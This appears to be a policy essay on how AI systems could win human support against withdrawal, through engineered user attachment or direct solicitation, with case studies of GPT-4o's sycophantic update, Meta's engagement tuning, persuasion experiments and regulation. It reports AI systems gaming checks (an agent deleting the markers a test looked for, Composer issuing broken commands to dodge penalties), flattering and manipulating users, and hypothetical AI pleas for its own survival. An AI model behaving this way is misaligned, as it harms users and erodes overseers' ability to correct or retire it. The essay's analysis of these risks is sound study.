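One argument for fearing solicitation more than selection is that solicitation adapts faster. The planning assistant can rewrite a failed letter the same afternoon, while the telephone assistant's manner spreads only as people buy, copy or imitate it. That could give developers years to notice a growing attachment problem but perhaps only days to notice a persuasion campaign. The difference depends on how long each round of selection takes, and some companies have made the rounds very short.

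### Three ways to adapt

Lo and Zhao's *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* compares three ways a population can adjust when its environment changes. Under Darwinian evolution, individuals inherit a fixed behaviour, and the population adapts only because those with better behaviour leave more offspring. Under Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn during their lives and pass on what they have learned. Agent-directed evolution adds a search in which an individual decides how many variants of its behaviour to try, keeps the best and goes on learning from there.

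The environment in the model is simple. In each generation one of two actions succeeds, and only the individuals that chose it reproduce. A lineage whose members all choose the same action dies out the first time that action fails, so the lineage does best by spreading its bets. If an action succeeds with probability p and a share f of the lineage chooses it, the growth that the lineage loses in each generation, measured in logarithms, is

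loss = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

The loss is zero when f equals p. Suppose the action's chance of success rises from 40 to 60 per cent, while nearly everyone still chooses it 40 per cent of the time. Their loss is then 0.081, so a lineage that already chooses it 60 per cent of the time outgrows the rest by about 8 per cent a generation.

Lo and Zhao simulated this change 200,000 times, with one individual in 10,000 already behaving in the new best way. Learning closed a tenth of the remaining gap in each generation, and each variant closed a random share of it, up to half. The table shows how long the population took to eliminate 99 per cent of its initial loss.

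| Way of adapting | Generations needed |
|---|---|
| Darwinian | 145 |
| Lamarckian | 22 |
| Agent-directed, trying one variant | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, trying five variants | 4.1 |

Selection alone is slow here mainly because the right behaviour starts out rare. Lo and Zhao prove that the time to adapt grows without limit as the starting share shrinks towards zero. If nobody has the behaviour, the population never adapts, because the model leaves out mutation. Learning removes this delay because the majority can improve rather than be replaced.

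In this example, though, learning must close more than 7.8 per cent of the gap in each generation to beat selection in the long run. When it closed only 1 per cent, the Lamarckian population needed 223 generations, longer than selection took by itself.

Directed search has a different weakness, which is that the agent in the model relies on an outside evaluator to pick the best variant. If the evaluator has the wrong target, the agent approaches it as quickly as it would the right one, and trying more variants gets it there sooner. Lo and Zhao's real-world example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents modify their own code. One agent got a perfect score on a check for made-up tool use by removing the markers that the check looked for.

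Selection can eventually correct such a mistake because it acts on actual outcomes, but the correction may be very slow if the target is only slightly wrong. If the evaluator aimed for 55 per cent instead of the correct 60, a lineage that aimed for 60 would have an advantage of about half a per cent a generation. By Lo and Zhao's formula, that lineage would need roughly 1,800 generations to grow from one individual in 10,000 to half the population.

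Applying the model to the two routes takes some interpretation, because it isn't about winning human support. The planning assistant comes closest to agent-directed evolution, with the council's replies as its evaluator. A telephone assistant that gains customers without ever changing is a Darwinian case. But if the supplier trains each new version on the calls residents liked, it passes on acquired improvements, as in Lamarckian evolution. If it also tests several candidates and keeps the favourite, it is doing the kind of search that makes the agent in the model so fast. The supplier decides how much to search, and the AI system needs no aim of its own.

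### How often the old model is replaced

Even pure selection can be quick if the generations are short. The usual way to calculate its speed uses a variant's odds, meaning its share of the population divided by everyone else's share. In each generation, the odds multiply by the variant's relative fitness, w:

odds after t generations = starting odds × wᵗ

Suppose that 1 per cent of the chatbots in use have an especially endearing manner, and that people keep and copy them 10 per cent more than the others. The ratio of endearing chatbots to others starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. They make up half the population when 1.1ᵗ = 99, so t = ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48 generations. With an advantage of only 2 per cent, this takes about 232 generations.

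| Time between generations | 10% advantage | 2% advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 24 years | 116 years |
| One month | 4 years | 19 years |
| Two weeks | 22 months | 9 years |
| Five hours | 10 days | 48 days |

Starting rarity matters less than the phrase "without limit" suggests. At the 10 per cent advantage, a variant that starts at 0.01 per cent needs about 97 generations, only twice as many as one that starts at 1 per cent. The length of a generation matters far more, and it depends on how often developers test and replace their models.

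OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, roughly one every ten weeks. Meta moved faster with the chatbot characters that people can create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes eight versions deployed between August 2024 and April 2025, roughly one a month. In a seven-day A/B test of each version, Meta randomly gave some users the new model and others the old one and compared their behaviour. Seven of the eight versions increased engagement. The best results were an 8.8 per cent rise in how regularly people used the chatbots and a 19.4 per cent rise in how much active users did with them.

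*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, which makes a coding tool rather than AI companions, retrains its model Composer on users' responses and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor needed only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of Tab, its code-suggestion model, and collect the data for the next round of training.

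Developers have a technical reason to keep the update cycle short, because frequent updates give them fresher data, which can improve the next model more. In one of Meta's tests, a model trained on conversations with the latest version got 10.6 per cent more use from active users than one trained on conversations with earlier versions.

The odds rule may even understate how fast selection works. It describes a variant that spreads gradually as people choose it over its rivals, which fits competition between companies reasonably well. Within one company, though, the winner of a test can go to all users at once. OpenAI took two days to move its April 2025 update from a small test group to all of ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users.

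But attachment takes time to form, which limits how quickly selection can favor it. Kirk and colleagues found an effect of warmth on people's interest in AI companionship after weeks of use, but not after a single conversation. A company that replaces its model every five hours doesn't have time to see who becomes attached to each version. Even Meta's seven-day tests are too short for that. Fast cycles can select only for early signs, such as a thumbs-up or a return visit the next day, which may not lead to a bond.

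### OpenAI's April 2025 update

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-documented case of a company choosing a model by its users' reactions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

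*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reconstructs the decision from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions of the update, and OpenAI tested a handful of them on some users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

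The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone felt something was wrong with HH because it did too much to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. But OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. Its other evaluations looked good, and the company decided to trust the users who had liked the model.

OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Less than a week passed between the start of the release and the end of the rollback.

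The case for attachment-based selection has lacked evidence that a developer chose one candidate over another because users came back to it more often. HH is close to an example, but the detail about daily visits comes from employees' accounts, not a published record. People also return to a chatbot because it is useful, which is how OpenAI's spokesperson explained the company's interest in the figure.

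The withdrawal is good evidence for the sceptics who trust human control. OpenAI undid a bad choice within days, under pressure from users. Its most vocal customers hated HH, much as the warmest setting put off participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial. The model was only days old, so few people had had time to grow attached to it.

But OpenAI went back to a version from late March, called GG, which was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't want to restore an older version because it would lose GG's improvements in maths, science and coding. Biologists use the term hitchhiking for a trait that persists because it comes with another trait that selection favours. A less flattering default model, GPT-5, arrived only in August, so the milder flattery lasted months after the extreme kind was withdrawn within days. That was long enough for attachment to form.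 GG was also released just before the sudden rise in spiral personas, which Lopez dated to the start of April, though the timing doesn't prove that GG caused it.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. This should discourage shallow flattery, which people tire of. It could also select for attachment more directly than before, because someone who has bonded with a chatbot may well report being satisfied with it months later. The effect depends largely on whether OpenAI can distinguish users who are better off from users who would just miss the chatbot.

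### What slows a persuader

A persuader can change its approach within seconds, but only with people who are listening. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. It estimates that persuading a voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot, including the cost of reaching people, and $100 with ordinary campaign methods. Ordinary campaigns were still much easier to expand, because it was hard to get large numbers of people to talk to the chatbot. The researchers expected this obstacle to shrink as more people used chatbots.

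A chatbot with regular users can still have few chances to persuade them. In the field experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot that people already used argued for a position only when the subject came up naturally. The subject rarely came up, so after eight weeks the chatbot had changed opinions about a tenth as much as one openly persuasive conversation did. The petition experiments avoided this problem by paying people to have the conversation.

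A persuader also needs to find out what worked. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says about 10,000 AI agents reached the solution in 88 hours, then spent 17 hours verifying it with a proof-checking program. Lo and Zhao use this as an example of how far a system can go by trying many possibilities in parallel. But a computer can check a proof, whereas testing a letter to a councillor requires the councillor's response. The council may vote on the planning assistant's contract only once every few years, and if it votes against the contract, the assistant may be shut down before it can learn from the result.

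Until then, the assistant has to judge its letters by weaker signs. A polite reply might mean that a member is being persuaded or that she wants the letters to stop. If the assistant mistakes politeness for support, writing more letters will make it better at getting polite replies without necessarily winning more support.

Failed attempts also hurt the assistant, because a bad letter uses up goodwill with one of the few councillors whose votes matter. The agent in Lo and Zhao's model can discard a bad variant without anyone minding. Lo and Zhao find that an agent should try fewer variants as each one uses more resources. The assistant could instead practise on simulated councillors, but Jackson and colleagues avoided simulated users even for coding because people are much harder to imitate than computers.

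These limits are weaker for a system with many copies. Thousands of assistants in different counties could pool what they learn and improve an approach that failed in one place before the next council votes. But the copies need some way to share their lessons. If they exchange notes, a developer can look for the notes. If the developer retrains the model on their conversations, the persuader improves through the same feedback loop that drives selection. Williams and colleagues' experiment with simulated users suggests that such a loop can teach a model to single out susceptible people without the model planning to.

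### How slow and how blind

Some kinds of selection are slow. Rival companies may take months to notice a popular manner and build it into their own models, and a home-made companion may never spread beyond its owner. But selection is not slow when a company tests new versions on live users every month and gives the winner to everyone.

Whether the selection is blind is harder to judge, because the AI system and the company may have different aims. HH could win its test without GPT-4o wanting anything. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended to release a flattering model, but the staff could see which version brought people back, and some had noticed the flattery. At Meta, Nie and colleagues state that their goal was to increase engagement. Over 15 versions, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45 to 60 per cent, and the share that lectured people fell from about 25 to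 under 18 per cent.

These companies couldn't see the difference between what they measured and what they wanted. Meta trained scoring models to predict which replies people would prefer. The scoring model built on user conversations rated the twelfth version's replies above the old ones 70.7 per cent of the time, an unusually high figure. But active users engaged 2.9 per cent less with the chatbots than before. The new version had learned to score well on the scoring model, much as Lo and Zhao's agent gets ever closer to a mistaken target. Meta responded by aiming for smaller gains in each round.

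Nie and colleagues also found that people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common, so a model trained to earn thumbs-ups would learn to flatter. They therefore used predicted thumbs-ups only to help choose training examples, not as a direct reward. This deliberate steering can slow the drift towards flattery, but its aim was engagement, so the same care could make a model better at keeping people engaged.

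Fast selection can also produce tricks that look planned. Cursor originally excluded cases where Composer issued an invalid command from its training data. Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. The developers found the trick and were able to fix it quickly because they produced a new version every few hours. They also had the advantage that programmers soon complain about code that doesn't work. The developer of a companion chatbot lacks that advantage, because a lonely user may be delighted with a chatbot that does them no good.

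Commercial pressure favours more of this kind of optimisation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange", with a goal of raising daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year. Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* describes a later memo in which OpenAI's chief executive called for "better use of user signals". The goal and the memo make it less likely that OpenAI would ignore a version that people kept coming back to, though neither shows that the company went on to select for attachment.

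A capable agent would still adapt faster than selection to any single decision about its own future, because selection has no foresight. The agent could notice that the council is divided, pick out the seventh member and prepare for a vote next Tuesday. But the company's feedback loop is faster at changing how a chatbot talks to hundreds of millions of people, because they already use it and their reactions arrive every day.

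## Which route is easier to detect and forbid

A way of winning support does less damage if people can detect and ban it. The case for fearing attachment more than solicitation relies partly on two assumptions. The first is that an AI system's pleas would reveal what it was doing and a law could stop them. This holds much better for letters to officials than for private conversations. The second is that nobody can detect or outlaw a user's growing attachment. This is partly out of date, because China and several American states now have rules on emotional dependence, although proving a breach may be hard.

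### Eight weeks of hidden argument

The best evidence for the first assumption comes from a field experiment on stealth persuasion, in which a chatbot adds arguments to ordinary conversations without telling the user its aim. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla built an assistant that could search the web, read files and speak, much like popular commercial ones. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and gave them four weeks to get used to it.

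In August 2026 the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of these people to three groups. In the stealth group, the assistant argued against each person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did this at most once per conversation, and only when there was a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant. After eight weeks, people in one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view from the start.

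The stealth assistant moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is roughly how much people ordinarily differ. The overt conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the stealth assistant would shift support by about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from chance, and the overt conversation would shift it by 21 points.

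Part of the problem was that the assistant had few openings. It raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of the stealth group's conversations, although the researchers had chosen the subject because it touches on jobs, money and AI. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's version of the assistant, and the share of the group who had encountered it rose to 60 per cent by the end.

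However, more openings might not have helped much. Participants in the top third for openings in their earlier conversations had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those in the bottom third, but changed their minds no more. A typical stealth conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the overt one.

Participants noticed the stealth persuasion a little. They rated the assistant 0.13 standard deviations higher for "trying to persuade" them and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they used it just as much during the experiment. The overt conversation was about ten times as persuasive, but it raised the same rating by 1.55 standard deviations, about twelve times as much.

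Velez and colleagues conclude that a company can't persuade people much without doing it openly, and that open persuasion is easier to regulate and more likely to annoy customers. They also argue that independent auditors could catch covert persuasion by repeatedly sending a chatbot the same prompts and watching for more political answers. But the researchers changed only the assistant's instructions, and a company that trained a model to persuade might persuade people more effectively. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, which could have made them warier.

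### When the subject is the AI itself

An AI system arguing for its own survival would have far more openings than the assistant in the experiment. Basic income seldom comes up in conversation with a chatbot, but users thank the chatbot, say goodbye, ask how it is and complain that the new version is worse. Brief mentions of its survival might still achieve little, but an attached user may be happy to discuss the AI's future for an hour, which is much closer to the overt conversation.

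Such a conversation would be overt only in that the user knows the AI's aim. When a campaign buys a television advertisement, its opponents, journalists and regulators can all watch it. If the telephone assistant asks a resident to ring the council, she knows about the request and the supplier may have a recording, but the council knows only that she rang. Overt persuasion is therefore easier to regulate only if someone other than the user can see it.

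How many conversations an auditor must read depends on how rare the appeals are. If a share p of conversations contains one, and the auditor reads a random sample, the number needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one is

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

If the rate is 3.4 per cent, as in the experiment, an auditor needs 87 conversations for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one case. If one conversation in 100,000 contains a plea for the system's survival, the auditor needs about 300,000. A developer can search that many automatically, but an outsider usually has no access to the records.

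An outsider can hold test conversations instead, but these will miss appeals that a system makes only to certain people. The model that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' ratings encouraged gullible users and gave everyone else sound advice, so an auditor posing as a sensible user would have found nothing wrong. In *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, a European Policy Centre paper, Goutbeek (2026) points out that regulators have no clear way to observe personalised relationships that last for months or years.

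Training on users' preferences could also make appeals harder to spot. Velez and colleagues took the opening messages of 437 stealth conversations, generated overtly persuasive replies to them, and scored these and the stealth replies with a model that predicts which replies people like. The stealth replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. If this holds for appeals about an AI's own future, a developer that selects popular replies will tend to favor subtle appeals over blunt ones.

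The planning assistant's letters are much easier to detect. Four councillors receive them, any of whom can show them to a reporter, and the supplier can search the outgoing mail. Solicitation is harder to detect when an agent talks to people who are already fond of it than when it writes to officials who owe it nothing.

### What the European ban must prove

Detecting a plea is of limited use if the plea is legal. The European Union's AI Act has banned certain kinds of manipulation since February 2025, and the rules for enforcing the ban have applied since August 2026. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

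An authority must prove four things. Someone must have sold, supplied or used the AI system. The system must have used subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. The techniques must have had "the objective, or the effect" of seriously impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. And this must have caused significant harm to someone, or been reasonably likely to.

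The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* apply the ban on manipulation to a system that learned to manipulate from its training data, or because manipulation earned it good ratings, whether or not any human intended this. The objective can belong to the company or to the AI system itself, and if there is no objective, the effect is enough for the ban to apply. However, the word "purposefully" in the ban seems to exempt a company that never planned to manipulate anyone. Goutbeek reads it this way, arguing that an authority would have to show intent, which is difficult when the behaviour emerged from training.

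The guidelines exempt manipulation that is "merely incidental", provided the company took suitable precautions against likely harm. They are also non-binding, as Germany's Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*, so a court could still agree with Goutbeek.

If the Commission is right, the ban covers both a system that plans its manipulation and one that users' ratings have made manipulative. Requiring significant harm then limits the ban more than requiring a purpose does. A resident whom the telephone assistant persuades to ring the council loses only a few minutes. Goutbeek similarly argues that voting for a different party harms nobody in particular, even if the power to steer millions of votes is dangerous. Human control could likewise weaken without any supporter being harmed.

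The ban applies even less to the planning assistant's letters, because it does not cover lawful persuasion and an honest letter contains no manipulation. Such a plea may be easy to detect, but the ban gives nobody the power to stop it.

The ban fits some cases of attachment better. The Commission's examples include a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, which could lead to suicidal behaviour. The Commission also accepts in its guidelines that psychological harm can build up slowly, and that harm may count as significant for elderly people or children when it wouldn't for others. But authorities normally ask how a technique would affect an average member of the targeted group, so if only a few per cent of users become strongly attached, a company could argue that the average user is unharmed. The guidelines do allow authorities to look at individuals when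 manipulation is highly personalised.

In May 2026, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* said that AI companions that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities in harmful ways may fall under the existing ban. It proposed monitoring companions more closely instead of adding a new ban.

A wider European law may follow. The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed in November 2026, would ban online interfaces designed or run in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". This wording doesn't require significant harm. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that fines could reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

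According to Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, the proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a legally protected decision and recognises that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. Both changes would help in a case about a recently widowed resident who can't bring herself to give up her daily call. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that the proposal and a proposed law on children's safety would be the first EU legislation to use the term "addictive design" in binding provisions. But the European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions on the proposal, and Sibony and colleagues leave open how well it would protect people who deal with AI agents.

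### Rules on emotional dependence

China regulates the bond more directly. Its measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* (Duball) describes them as one of the first comprehensive national policies on companion chatbots. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets out the duties article by article. Providers may not cater excessively to users, induce emotional dependency or addiction, or damage users' real relationships. They also may not obstruct a user who wants to leave or design a service to replace real social contact.

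When a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must display reminders that the content comes from an AI, and another reminder after every two consecutive hours of use. These reminders address deception and long sessions better than attachment. A person can know that a companion is software and still miss it, and the telephone assistant's daily calls would never last long enough to trigger the two-hour reminder.

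The measures also require a provider to get separate consent before it trains a model on sensitive personal information from users' conversations. This could slow selection by limiting how much one version's most intimate conversations shape the next. But attached users may readily consent, and a thumbs-up on a harmless chat about grandchildren may not count as sensitive information.

Work assistants fall outside the measures because they aren't supposed to provide continuing emotional interaction. But Shi and colleagues argue that practical requests can drift into personal ones, so the measures may not protect a clerk who bonds with the planning assistant.

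The fines are at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which is tiny by European standards. The authorities can also suspend new registrations or order a provider to stop the service, which is a much greater threat to a company.

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve US states that had enacted companion chatbot laws by mid-2026. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, compares the wording of three. California's law has applied since January 2026, and Oregon's and Washington's take effect in January 2027. All three require companies to have procedures for users who mention suicide and, with some differences, to disclose that the chatbot isn't human. Only Oregon and Washington restrict techniques that keep users emotionally engaged, and only for minors.

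Washington's list of forbidden techniques is unusually specific. It includes praise designed to foster attachment, prompts to return for companionship, simulated loneliness when a child tries to leave, and requests for gifts, purchases or other spending "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". The last item comes close to banning strategic solicitation, but it covers requests for money, not requests for letters to a council. Oregon requires reasonable measures to stop an AI companion from telling a minor that it is sentient or simulating emotional dependence on the minor.

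| Rule | Main thing an enforcer must show about emotional influence | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A manipulative technique impaired people's decisions and caused, or was likely to cause, significant harm | Everyone |
| China's measures | The service induced dependency or addiction, or the provider designed it to | Everyone, with extra duties towards minors and the elderly |
| Washington | The operator lacked reasonable measures against the listed techniques | Known minors, and users of chatbots directed to minors |
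| Oregon | The operator lacked reasonable measures against the listed behaviour | Users whom the operator has reason to believe are minors |
| California | No rule on emotional engagement; failures of disclosure or of safety procedures | Everyone, with extra duties towards known minors |

None of these rules expressly forbids an AI system from asking an adult to campaign for its survival. The omission matters because voters, councillors and the people who run AI companies are nearly all adults. Protecting children from manipulative companions is worthwhile but does little to protect human control in the near future.

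### Who answers for a bond nobody planned

Several parties helped create the residents' fondness for the telephone assistant. A developer trained the underlying model, the supplier tuned it on residents' ratings, and the county decided which residents it should call. Each could truthfully say it never set out to make anyone dependent.

American state laws place the duty on the "operator", meaning whoever makes the chatbot available to users. In Oregon and Washington, the definition also covers whoever controls the chatbot or access to it. Under such a law, the county could be responsible for behaviour it neither designed nor understands. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) warns that companies which license a chatbot may know little about its full capabilities and have little control over its design. The Chinese measures put most duties on the service provider and also require app stores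 to check that the provider has completed its safety assessment.

The European guidelines divide responsibility according to how much control each party has. The developer or supplier has to build in safeguards, and the organisation using the system must not bypass them. An authority asks whether each party could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took suitable measures. The authority judges this objectively, so a company can't avoid responsibility by never checking whether its users were becoming dependent.

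This makes it less important that nobody intended the bond. After the protests over GPT-4o in August 2025, any large developer would struggle to argue that it couldn't foresee strong attachment. But a company can still dispute the cause, because the guidelines exclude harm from outside factors it couldn't foresee, such as events in a user's private life. A supplier could blame a resident's loneliness and cite the trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which the topic of conversation mattered more than the model's warmth.

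Responsibility is hardest to assign once a lineage has spread beyond its developer. The European ban still applies to providers who release a model's weights for free. But the Act places no duties on someone who uses an AI system for purely personal purposes, so a user who rebuilds a lost companion at home may not be accountable to anyone. If a persona spreads because people post its conversations and other developers train on them, each developer is responsible only for its own product, not for the spread.

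Solicitation raises the same difficulty. If the planning assistant decides by itself to write to the council, an authority can't fine the assistant and must instead ask whether the supplier or the county should have foreseen and prevented the letters, as it would with a bond. A supplier that had tested for such pleas and found almost none could call the letters incidental.

### Testing for a tactic and testing for a bond

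Developers can look for manipulative tactics before they release a model, because the tactics appear in the text. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 and the audit of companion apps by De Freitas and colleagues both looked for such tactics in the text. Velez and colleagues replayed participants' earlier conversations with the persuasive instruction in place and counted how often the assistant would have raised basic income. Developers could likewise replay real conversations with each new version of a model and count its pleas.

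Such tests measure what a model tends to do. Measuring how well it can persuade when told to requires human participants. In a separate experiment, Velez and colleagues had people discuss basic income with one of the two models behind their assistant. DeepSeek V3.2 moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.82. A model's score on this kind of test doesn't show how often it would plead for itself, if at all.

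Emotional reliance is harder to test for because it may not show in a single reply and can take weeks to develop. To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, a developer would need about 1,570 people for each version it compared. A company with hundreds of millions of users can easily find that many, but time is a bigger obstacle if it releases a new version every month.

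Companies can search their records for signs of attachment. OpenAI used this kind of monitoring to estimate heightened attachment among ChatGPT users. Monitoring can roughly show how common the problem is, but not whether the model caused the attachment or what those users would do if the model disappeared. China's mandatory safety assessments cover how long people use a service, which is easy to measure but doesn't distinguish a devoted user from a busy one.

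Short tests can also miss problems that appear only in long conversations. Goutbeek cites an investigation by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, whose researchers posed as 13-year-olds. Within two minutes, ChatGPT explained how to self-harm, and after 65 minutes it wrote a detailed suicide plan. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards work less well in long conversations, which are also where bonds are likely to form.

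European rules encourage developers to look harder for manipulation than for attachment. The code of practice for general-purpose AI treats harmful manipulation as a risk that developers of the largest models must address. Goutbeek objects that these duties depend on how much computing power went into a model, even though people have also become intensely attached to small, older models. Researchers face another obstacle, because they would have to treat a chatbot as a medical device in a clinical study of its effects on psychiatric patients, even though the same patients can use it freely at home.

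Goutbeek proposes an independent testing body modelled on Euro NCAP, which has published crash ratings for new cars since 1997. The new body would compare chatbots on flattery, emotional manipulation and responses to people in crisis, and publish the results. Euro NCAP has no power to ban a car, but when the Rover 100 received one star, demand collapsed and the manufacturer stopped making it.

A poor rating may not have this effect on a chatbot that people love. Drivers don't want a car that protects them badly in a crash, but a companion chatbot might get a low score for flattery that its users enjoy. Ratings should have more influence on buyers who aren't attached, such as a county choosing its first telephone assistant. They may have less influence when the county renews the contract, because residents could be attached to the assistant by then.

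## What happened when attached users lost their AI systems

In the county example, the council gave way when residents rang in tears. Real companies have also given way, but mostly not for long. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, restored it within days, and retired it from ChatGPT six months later despite renewed protests. In July 2026, several Chinese platforms shut down companions that their users had made, and didn't restore them despite a month of complaints. So far, attachment has made withdrawing an AI system slower and harder, but not impossible. It might have been much harder still if more of the companies' users had been attached, or if outsiders had held the weights.

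### GPT-4o's six extra months

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 as the new default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Other users complained about broken workflows. By 10 August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company would bring the model back. He wrote that people seemed more strongly attached to particular AI models than to earlier kinds of technology, and that suddenly withdrawing models they relied on for work had been a mistake.

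OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying customers. Altman said OpenAI would watch how much people used the old models before deciding how long to keep them, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese history of the campaign to save GPT-4o. TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026) reports that Altman also promised "plenty of notice" before any retirement.

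OpenAI could still change what these customers got. In September 2025 it began testing a system that switched individual messages on sensitive or emotional topics to GPT-5 or a reasoning model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said these models would handle such conversations with extra care (reproduced in Willison, 2025). People who had fought to keep GPT-4o could now lose it during the conversations that mattered most to them. Users started another petition, but OpenAI kept the system.

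On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, giving most users only 15 days' notice. Business and education customers could keep using it until 3 April in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Later that year, the company gave users of GPT-4.5 30 days' notice and users of o3, a reasoning model, 90 days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* (2026).

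OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The organisers of a petition published on 2 February replied that ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically for months, so they had to change back by hand, and that free users couldn't choose GPT-4o at all. Counting only the people who could choose GPT-4o would give a much higher figure. If one ChatGPT user in 20 paid, for example, it would be 2 per cent.

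The default setting was therefore itself a form of control. OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and left GPT-4o as an option for paying customers, which let the old model's following shrink before the company tried to retire it again. Nothing shows that OpenAI planned this, but the delay probably made the second withdrawal easier than the first.

The delay may also have done harm. Families began suing OpenAI in August 2025, and in November plaintiffs filed seven more lawsuits, alleging that GPT-4o had manipulated users' emotions in long conversations. If the allegations are true, OpenAI kept a harmful model available for six months because people were fond of it, although the switching system may have reduced the danger.

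OpenAI's announcement also contains some of the best evidence that attachment to one model can influence later ones. The company said paying users who wanted GPT-4o back had told it they preferred the model's "conversational style and warmth", and that their feedback had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The changes included a friendlier style and controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

This falls short of the full loop that people who fear attachment-based selection describe. OpenAI read the feedback and decided what to do about it, and a user who dislikes warmth can reduce it. The company also retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, only a month after GPT-4o, so it could evidently remove individual models quite easily. A company may find it harder to give up a manner that its customers expect from every new model.

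### What the protesters said they had lost

Not everyone who protested was attached to GPT-4o. For *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Huiqian Lai collected 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and sorted them by what the writer seemed to have lost. About 27 per cent showed relational attachment, such as grief for a friend, and 13 per cent showed dependence on the model for work. These figures include the 6 per cent that showed both. Most posts fitted none of the study's categories.

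Lai found that 27.7 per cent of posts that mentioned a loss of choice also made claims about users' rights, compared with 14.9 per cent of other posts. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were not clearly more likely to use the language of grief and betrayal. Some of the anger may therefore have been about how OpenAI withdrew the model, and a company can change that by giving notice or letting people keep the old version for a while. Rights-based claims were most common, at 51.6 per cent, in posts that described the change as forced, but there were only 31 such posts.

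The hashtag selected people who wanted GPT-4o back, and the posts came from 381 accounts, so the study can't show how many ChatGPT users were attached. But it helps explain why attached users put so much pressure on OpenAI. Few of them wrote about moving their companion to another service, which Lai thinks was because they saw it as inseparable from the model. One user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." People who believe this have a strong reason to demand the model's return instead of switching to another service.

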